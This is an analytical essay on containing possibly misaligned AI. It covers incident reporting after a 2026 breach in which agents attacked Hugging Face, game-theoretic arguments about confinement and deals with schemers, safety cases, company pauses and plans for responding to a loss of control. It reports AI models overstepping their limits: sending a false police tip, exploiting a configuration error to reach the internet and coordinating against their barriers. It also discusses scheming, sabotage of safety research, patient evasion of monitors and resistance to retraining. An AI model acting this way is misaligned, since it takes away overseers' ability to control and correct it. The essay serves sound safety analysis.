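If OpenAI's barriers had held in July, the public would probably have heard nothing at the time. Hugging Face would have had no attack to announce, and OpenAI had not publicised the earlier trouble. The law might not have required OpenAI to disclose a stopped attempt. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, even the actual attack did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require companies to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. This supports Kulveit's claim that containment would keep such events quiet.

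But failures outside a company can also go unnoticed. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect this until late September, and the police heard about it in early October. In both cases the AI had already acted in the outside world, and Anthropic itself seems to have worked out what had happened. The commenter who defended detection would expect this. Kulveit could reply that OpenAI's public disclosure had prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its tests.

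One way to meet both concerns is to keep the barriers and make companies report what the barriers stop. Hoefer describes federal guidance published in October that moves in this direction. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, because repeated close calls can reveal weaknesses that a single accident would not.

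The guidance is voluntary. The White House's AI task force has called incident disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

Companies also have reason to leave things out of their reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Limiting liability may bring in more reports, but it also weakens a threat that could make companies more careful.

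Even full reporting to the government would answer only part of Kulveit's argument. The new channels send information about near misses to three federal agencies, which may not publish it. Officials could use the reports to demand better safeguards, but public pressure like that after the July attack would be much harder to generate if the public never heard about the incidents.

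## Objections to forcing work from unwilling AI systems

Critics object on moral grounds that, if an AI has interests of its own, confining and monitoring it to extract work it would refuse may wrong it. They also make a strategic objection: an AI that expects only confinement, retraining or deletion has little to lose by resisting, so containment may encourage the resistance it is meant to prevent. Either objection could be right without the other, because whether an AI can suffer doesn't determine whether it will resist.

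### Whether containment could wrong an AI

Much of what a laboratory does to guard against its coding agent would be seriously wrong if done to an employee. The laboratory reads the agent's chain of thought, stages false situations to see how it behaves, and may retrain it to want something else. The agent can't resign. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* called using such methods on great numbers of misaligned AI systems a "potential moral horror".

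The commenter thought it might be worth accepting some moral horror to prevent an unaligned superintelligence, which would probably kill earlier AI systems along with people, but not "if it isn't even going to save the world". On this view, the moral objection is strongest for people who already doubt that containment will achieve much.

A defender of control was sympathetic to this objection but saw little wrong with the techniques themselves, unless it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. They also wanted developers to learn their AI systems' preferences and try to satisfy them. This could include preserving an AI's weights so that people could run it again later and compensate it for its work. Another commenter favoured paying AI systems and offering them massive rewards once people had solved the main safety problems.

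The defender's reply works well for a barrier that only stops the coding agent from attacking somebody. It works less well if the agent wants to leave because it dislikes the work, since the barrier also stops it from leaving. The defender conceded that an AI unwilling to work for any payment on offer would be "a pretty bad situation", but argued that control would not make it notably worse. Control would let people enforce a contract and would weaken the AI's negotiating position. Weakening its position is close to what the critic objects to, because a worker who can't leave has to accept worse terms.

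A laboratory could confine an agent without forcing it to work, by letting it turn down tasks. The laboratory would lose some work, and a scheming agent could refuse the most valuable safety research. But open refusals would be easier to notice than deliberately poor work.

### Whether an AI has interests at all

The moral objection depends on whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning that things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally. Whether any present system is one remains unsettled. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe disagreements among both philosophers and scientists. Some philosophers think subjective experience is enough to make a being a moral patient, others require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and others look to whether the being has goals that events can satisfy or frustrate. Scientists disagree about what produces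 consciousness. Some theories concern how information moves through a mind, while others require a body or effects found in biological brains.

A coding agent might count as a moral patient on one theory of moral status and as an ordinary tool on another. Its statements about its feelings won't settle the question, because it learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote.

Salib and Goldstein say that denying protection to AI systems that can suffer would lead to a moral catastrophe. However, removing safeguards to protect machines that have no interests would create risk without benefiting anyone. Uncertainty about whether AI systems have interests favours measures that cost little and don't weaken safeguards. Storing a retired agent's weights is one example, although it benefits the agent only if running again would be good for it.

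Salib and Goldstein doubt that concern for AI welfare will persuade many people to accept larger costs. Factory farming, for example, is legal and common even though many animals can suffer. They prefer to argue from human safety, because that argument depends only on how AI systems behave, which people can observe.

### The conflict game

Their safety argument starts from the AI's current legal status as its developer's property, which allows the developer to retrain or delete it at will. The developer has good commercial reason to do so, because an AI that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. A misaligned AI that understands this expects to be retrained or deleted whatever it does, so threatening to punish it adds no deterrent. People can work this out too, which gives them a reason to act against the AI first.

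Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game with two players, people and AI. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. An attack by people is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and "total control", so the strictest forms of containment count as attacks. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

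| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and people do better by attacking whatever the AI does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

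Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked and that a war between two prepared sides destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein apply the model to AI of roughly human ability, which could either win or lose. A weaker AI gains nothing by attacking, and a much stronger one may have nothing to fear.

### Whether confinement provokes resistance

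*Beyond Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on this model, concludes that relying on control may be "a dangerously unstable strategy". But the model supports a narrower claim, because the AI has so little to lose when it expects never to get anything it wants, and barriers alone don't create that expectation. A laboratory could keep every barrier around its coding agent and still offer the agent something for cooperating.

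Suppose success in an attack is worth *V* to the agent, getting caught is worth nothing, and continuing to cooperate is worth *C*. If *p* is its chance of success, it does better by attacking when:

*p* × *V* > *C*

If the agent expects deletion even when it behaves well, *C* is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. If *V* is 5,000 and the guards hold *p* to 0.1 per cent, any reward for cooperation worth more than 5 is enough to deter an attack. If *p* is 50 per cent, the reward has to be worth more than 2,500. On these invented figures, good barriers greatly reduce the reward needed to give an AI a reason to cooperate, so the strategic objection supports adding rewards more than it supports removing barriers.

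An agent that expects to run for years can wait for a good opportunity to resist, but one that expects to be deleted and replaced next month may have to take a poor one. Threatening early deletion could therefore lead to more attempts, though guards would probably catch the hurried ones more easily.

There is little direct evidence on any of this. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals, but those experiments concern retraining and don't show that barriers make resistance more likely. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show it either, since the agents seem to have been focused on their test scores, not their confinement. A better experiment would compare similar agents that have different expectations about how people will treat them.

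### Why enforceable promises could help

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI a right not to be deleted or retrained, while people keep control of its labour. Suppose that with this right, people get 3,500 from exploiting an obedient AI and the AI gets 1,500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would get it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

This peace is fragile. If attacking an AI that doesn't fight back were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, they would still have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone and collect 3,000, but an AI that people leave alone does better by attacking. People also give something up whenever they honour rights of this kind, so an AI has reason to doubt that they will keep honouring them.

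Some critics of forced work would prefer to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could invent a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Both sides would gain, and a court could make either one pay for breaking the agreement. Unlike small contracts such as this one, a contract never to attack would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

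In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from attacking. Peace becomes the better choice if both sides expect trade to continue. Both might still attack, because neither wants to be the only peaceful side. Salib and Goldstein hope that changing the law would signal that people intend to cooperate.

The simple model ignores the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just require more exchanges, but it can also defeat the scheme. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, the total value of trading forever is:

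3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. If each exchange is worth 0.06 per cent less than the last, the total never passes 5,000, however long trade continues. A small, constant chance that the relationship will end has the same effect. If each trade brought larger gains, the total could pass 5,000 at a lower *d*, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may have too little future trade to protect.

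### Paying an AI to reveal its aims

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes a more limited approach, without first granting AIs general rights. In its example, set in March 2028, a laboratory's AI has automated software engineering, and a more capable model is on the way. The safety team can't tell whether the current AI is scheming. The laboratory might pay it to admit that it is misaligned and to help guard against the next model.

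Shlegeris explains in *Linkpost* (2025) that an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept a deal. But an early schemer with no reasonable chance of taking over might not have a better option. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers*, which Shlegeris wrote with Julian Stastny and Olli Järviniemi, adds that some schemers may have limited ambitions, so a tiny share of humanity's future resources could satisfy them. An AI that always wants more would be much harder to make a deal with.

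Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that developers also have to find out what the AI wants, which is difficult. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have been satisfied with credit for honestly reporting that a task was impossible.

An AI may also lie to get paid. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog worries that it could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms. The laboratory would therefore do better paying for evidence it can check, such as the location of a fault the AI has hidden in its code, than for a confession or a warning.

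### Making human promises credible

The AI has at least as much reason to distrust the laboratory. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (undated) describes AI systems as being in "a very vulnerable epistemic position", because people control so much of what the systems see and remember. Developers often test models with invented situations, and an offer of payment could easily be another test. If an AI believed a false offer and confessed, the developers might retrain it instead of paying it.

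Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests that companies adopt a public policy early. People would discuss it online, and later models could find those discussions in their training data or on the internet. A company could fake this record, but Forethought thinks an advanced model might be able to tell, or might consider such an elaborate fake unlikely. Forethought isn't sure that its draft is the best approach. An honesty policy would also restrict some of the deception that developers now use in tests, or at least require them to clearly mark serious offers.

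*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which avoids much of the problem. For example, the laboratory might give its agent an agreed amount of computing time this week in return for a particular piece of evidence. This is more believable than a promise to reward the agent after people have solved alignment, because that could be decades away and the promise would bind people who never agreed to it. An outside foundation could hold a longer-term payment, but the agent would still have to believe that the foundation existed.

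### Whether bargaining could replace containment

A bargain is reliable only while each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. At present, a laboratory is far stronger than its coding agent, and no court would make the laboratory keep a promise to the agent. A much more capable AI might be able to ignore the courts, and people would then depend on it continuing to find them useful.

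Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might gain from trading with people for a long time, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its computers even if it could do the job better, because its computing time is worth more elsewhere.

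The argument from trade works only if people don't use up the resource the AI is shortest of. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy might take over the world's power supply and leave people to starve. Showing that trade is profitable also doesn't show that it is more profitable than theft. A lawyer gains by hiring an accountant, but she might gain more by taking the accountant's house if nobody could stop her.

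Even Salib and Goldstein would keep some restrictions. They oppose giving AI systems rights to copy and improve themselves freely, or a right to privacy, which could hide the development of dangerous abilities. Under their scheme, an AI could own property and refuse a contract while people continued to monitor it, which would also help them check that it kept its side of a deal. Bargaining therefore seems much better suited to supplementing containment than replacing it, and a laboratory would still need barriers against an AI that rejected every offer.

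### A shared fear of successors

People and a misaligned AI may share an interest in avoiding more capable AI. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reasons as people to fear one. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts dismantling its creator's hardware for the steel in it.

Giving the new AI the same goal may not help. If each system scores points only for the paper clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a superior competitor. Salib expects many AI systems to recognise this danger before they can solve it, and to cooperate in resisting further improvement. He predicts that progress would pause at around human level if AI systems could decide.

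If he is right, the coding agent might sincerely want to help the laboratory inspect its successor. A commenter on Wentworth's essay used similar reasoning to question whether a scheming AI would sabotage safety research in particular, since a superintelligence might destroy that AI as readily as it would destroy people.

However, the agent might prefer to help its successor if it expects the successor to share its aims. The commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests varying the data and the order of training between generations, so that successive misaligned models are less likely to share aims. Developers would have to do this without making the new model's aims even harder to predict.

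The evidence from current systems is mixed. Copies of two different models cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that AI systems don't automatically treat each other as rivals. Claude Sonnet 5 also helped train a more capable model when Anthropic's researchers gave it the task. Neither case directly tests Salib's argument, which concerns AI systems that have lasting goals and understand what a successor might do to them. Such an AI would want its successor aligned with its own goals, so the laboratory could trust its warnings about the next model more than its advice on how to fix that model.

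## Containment as a temporary measure

The argument that containment must eventually fail is much less persuasive if containment only has to last through Carlsmith's "sweet spot", the period when AI is useful for safety research but still weak enough to contain.

Suppose the laboratory expects its coding agent and the next two models to fall within this range and to be in use for about 18 months. If the barriers hold, it gets 18 months of research from AI it doesn't trust. Its guards may also catch a model misbehaving, which would give the engineers a real case of misalignment to study. The laboratory can then use the research and the evidence to build AI systems it has good reason to trust. At the handoff, it stops relying on containment and lets those systems take over the safety work.

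This is the strongest form of the case for containment, and it depends on four conditions:

- Developers can tell when an AI is getting close to the limit of what they can contain.
- They spend the time on alignment, and not mainly on building stronger AI.
- They base the handoff on evidence that the new systems are trustworthy.
- Somebody stops development if that evidence doesn't arrive.

### Telling when the limit is near

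Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. Its overall ability also becomes harder to judge as it surpasses them at more things. He adds that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that aren't. A laboratory could therefore follow its agent's test scores closely and still miss the ability that lets the agent escape containment.

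Developers can also test the barriers directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously attacking its containment. As with other red teams, failed attacks are a poor guide to the remaining safety margin.

In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers could compare across companies. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text and code. Log-perplexity measures how badly it does this on material it hasn't seen:

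log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the same for the second, and n is the number of tokens. Perfect prediction would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

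The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with different scores on its own code:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Make good use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
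| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the range on the bottom row. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which of the earlier scores. A laboratory can use the measure to anticipate that its next model will be unfamiliar, but not to tell whether the barriers will hold.

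Log-perplexity can also miss large changes. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A laboratory that relied on log-perplexity alone might have kept the same safeguards throughout.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this problem from models with public weights. Among models with the same log-perplexity, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best public models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carries over to leading companies, a cap on log-perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if a cap made developers put all their effort into other kinds of training.

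### Whether the time goes to safety

An AI that can speed up safety research can usually also speed up research on building stronger AI. One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* asked why better ways of getting work out of AI would help safety research catch up, given that people would use them at least as eagerly to reach superintelligence.

Suppose superintelligence is six years away at the present pace and the research needed to align it would take ten. With the help of contained AI, both go five times faster:

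| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Time until superintelligence | 6 years | 1.2 years |
| Time until it can be aligned | 10 years | 2 years |
| Pause needed to close the gap | 4 years | 0.8 years |

Superintelligence still arrives first if AI speeds up both kinds of research by the same factor, however large, so the critic is right if nobody pauses. But containment shortens the necessary pause from four years to less than ten months, and competing companies or governments might accept that, though they would never accept four years. The laboratory could also use more of its AI labour for safety. If safety research went ten times faster while other research went five times faster, alignment would take one year and arrive first without a pause.

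A defender replied in the discussion that the same objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, but conceded that this doesn't make the objection wrong. Shlegeris answered that control isn't a complete plan for making AI safe. That is a fair defence of control as a field of research, but a weaker one of a company that uses containment to justify continuing development and has no plan for the rest of the safety problem.

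Another commenter suggested that if an AI is scheming, control might help safety research more than other research. The AI would have more reason to hold back on safety research, and could do so more easily because success there is harder to measure than in capability research. However, if scheming makes AI obviously useless for research, a way to get honest work out of it would also make smarter models more profitable, which the critic thought could speed up development further.

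The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the critic. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

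Alignment research can't always be separated from research that makes AI more capable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has usually been tied to general progress. For example, training on human feedback was a way to align models, and it was also the key to the first useful AI assistants. A laboratory could sincerely count much of its work as safety research and still bring superintelligence closer.

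### Handing safety work to AI

The systems that take over at the handoff would only have to be good enough to replace the laboratory's human safety researchers, and at least as trustworthy. Defenders think this would be easier to achieve than aligning a superintelligence.

But even to reach the easier target, the laboratory has to give an AI the intended aims and confirm that the AI has them. It adopted containment because it couldn't do that. Critics can therefore say that the handoff needs the research breakthroughs it is supposed to produce. Pachocki gives them some support when he says that there is no satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations, and that he doubts researchers will develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI.

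The problem is less severe if the handoff happens in stages. The laboratory could let an AI run experiments that people can repeat, then let it choose the experiments, and only much later let it judge whether a successor is safe. Success at each stage would be some evidence that the AI is ready for the next. But people are least able to check the judgement about successors, and mistakes there would do the most damage.

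Good behaviour under containment can also be weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose the engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that their agent is scheming. If the guards would catch a scheming agent 90 per cent of the time within a year, a year without incident lowers that estimate to about 2.4 per cent. If the agent is so patient that the guards would catch it only 1 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 19.8 per cent. Developers who use containment as a temporary measure intend to remove the barriers themselves, and an agent that expects this has good reason to be patient.

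The laboratory would need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent revealing its aims. Researchers could, for example, train models to have hidden aims and see how often their tests find them. If the tests found nearly all of them, finding none in the real agent would be much stronger evidence that it had none, although aims that researchers plant may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident.

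The handoff might also happen without anyone deciding on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Handing over each task saves time and may be reasonable by itself. But after enough of these steps, people would no longer be in charge of safety, and nobody would have had to show that the AI was ready.

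### A safety case with an expiry condition

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is one way to make developers produce that evidence. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and deploy.

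For an AI that developers believe is aligned, a safety case could argue that it wouldn't do serious harm. A case that rests on containment has to argue that it couldn't, even if it tried. For the coding agent, a very short version with invented figures might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can write and run research code on an isolated set of computers for 60 days without causing serious harm. |
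| Harms considered | It copies itself outside, runs unauthorised copies inside, or sabotages safety research. |
| Evidence | For each harm, attacks by a red team that included the agent itself all failed, with a margin for abilities the tests may have missed. |
| Assumptions | The computers have no internet connection, the red team made a real effort, and staff respond to every serious alert. |
| Response | A named person must stop the agent if an alert may be real, and has the authority to do so. |
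| Expiry | The case ends after 60 days. It ends at once if the agent receives more training or wider access, if anyone finds a way past a barrier, or if an assumption turns out to be false. |

Under the expiry condition, the agent stops unless somebody can show again that the barriers are sufficient, whereas without it the agent keeps running until somebody proves that it is dangerous, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The condition also prevents the laboratory from using evidence about one model to justify running a stronger one.

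OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. The company treats full safety cases as a goal, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines also cover who makes the decision. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The guidelines include something close to an expiry condition, since the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might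 invalidate the case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

OpenAI can now enforce some of these rules automatically. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and if the central system fails, it blocks all models until it recovers. The company can therefore stop quickly, but it is harder to tell whether its leaders will do so when stopping is expensive, since everyone with a veto works for a company that is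 racing its competitors.

### What companies did in 2026

AI companies' clearest promises to halt development used to be in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that call for a halt if a company's protections aren't good enough. Anthropic dropped its pledge to do this in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

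Both companies nevertheless paused some work after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the higher security standards caused significant costs and delays.

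OpenAI responded much better to a new incident in September than it had to the warnings before July. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A monitor detected it, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. By 23 October, OpenAI had also resumed internal use of its most advanced systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

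OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. But the company soon had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was harder to monitor. By early December, OpenAI was giving more developers and businesses access to its Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

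These decisions show that companies will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. However, OpenAI's pauses in training lasted weeks, far less than the ten months in the example above, and the company itself decided when to end them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety policy as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. There may be good reasons to update a policy that dates largely from 2023, but limits are much weaker if a company can rewrite them when its models reach them.

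The pauses also came after harm or a breach, whereas the fourth condition requires developers to stop when they lack evidence of safety. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, says two employees warned executives months before July that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has slowed some development.

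New procedures won't help much if people are afraid to use them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, who told its board that the dismissals were terrifying for their remaining colleagues. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accuses them of sharing sensitive information without following proper procedures, and denies dismissing people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dissent in each safety case will depend on employees believing they can safely object.

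### Limits for every developer

A company that stops alone may simply let a less careful rival take the lead. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Pachocki wrote the same month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

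Pachocki made this more specific in November. He proposed that developers agree on capability limits, based partly on log-perplexity, and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. This would make temporary containment a rule.

So far it is only a proposal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later OpenAI post, says that as of 1 December the company hadn't specified the first threshold or how to pass it. Companies would also have to agree on how to measure log-perplexity, since they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Mediafax reports that the Trump administration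 and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, oppose a slowdown.

Waiting also has risks. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for instance by securing important computer systems. This argument is strongest if some developers won't accept the limits. But it could also justify almost any acceleration, and he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

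### Planning for failure outside the laboratory

If developers may not stop in time, someone has to plan for what happens when containment fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers emergencies in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It argues that people can plan a response if control can be regained, but can only prepare for the other emergencies by making them less likely.

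The response depends on whether an AI is deliberately working against people. If it is, it will adapt, so authorities need a series of increasingly severe measures. Accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to supervise, may end once something breaks the connection between the systems. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the ones that halt trading on stock markets. He gives examples at three levels of severity:

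| Severity | Against a hostile AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries |

The July attack doesn't fit fully into either category, because the agents deliberately worked against their restrictions but also coordinated in a way nobody had planned. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap, and officials might have to act before they know which kind of case they face.

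Shutting down the infrastructure an AI depends on would contain it without eliminating it. If the AI had left dormant copies on other computers, they could start again when the power came back. People would therefore have to remove the threat before lifting the emergency measures, and a hostile AI might make this very difficult by hiding or by persuading people to help it.

The most severe measures could themselves do enormous harm. A long power cut would stop medical equipment and disrupt supplies of food and medicine, so officials might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance, which would make a shutdown less damaging and easier to authorise. He also suggests physical controls that no AI can override, such as switches that let people cut the power to a data centre by hand. These could make some otherwise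 hopeless situations recoverable, though with serious harm, and might deter an AI that was assessing its chances of success.

He considers such preparations easier to achieve politically than a pause in AI development. They would also be useful whether a company's barriers failed because of carelessness or because its AI had outgrown them. But the plan doesn't explain how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, or how countries would respond to one another's shutdowns. Detection can be slow, as it was at OpenAI in July, and people who responded late would have to deal with whatever the AI had done in the meantime.
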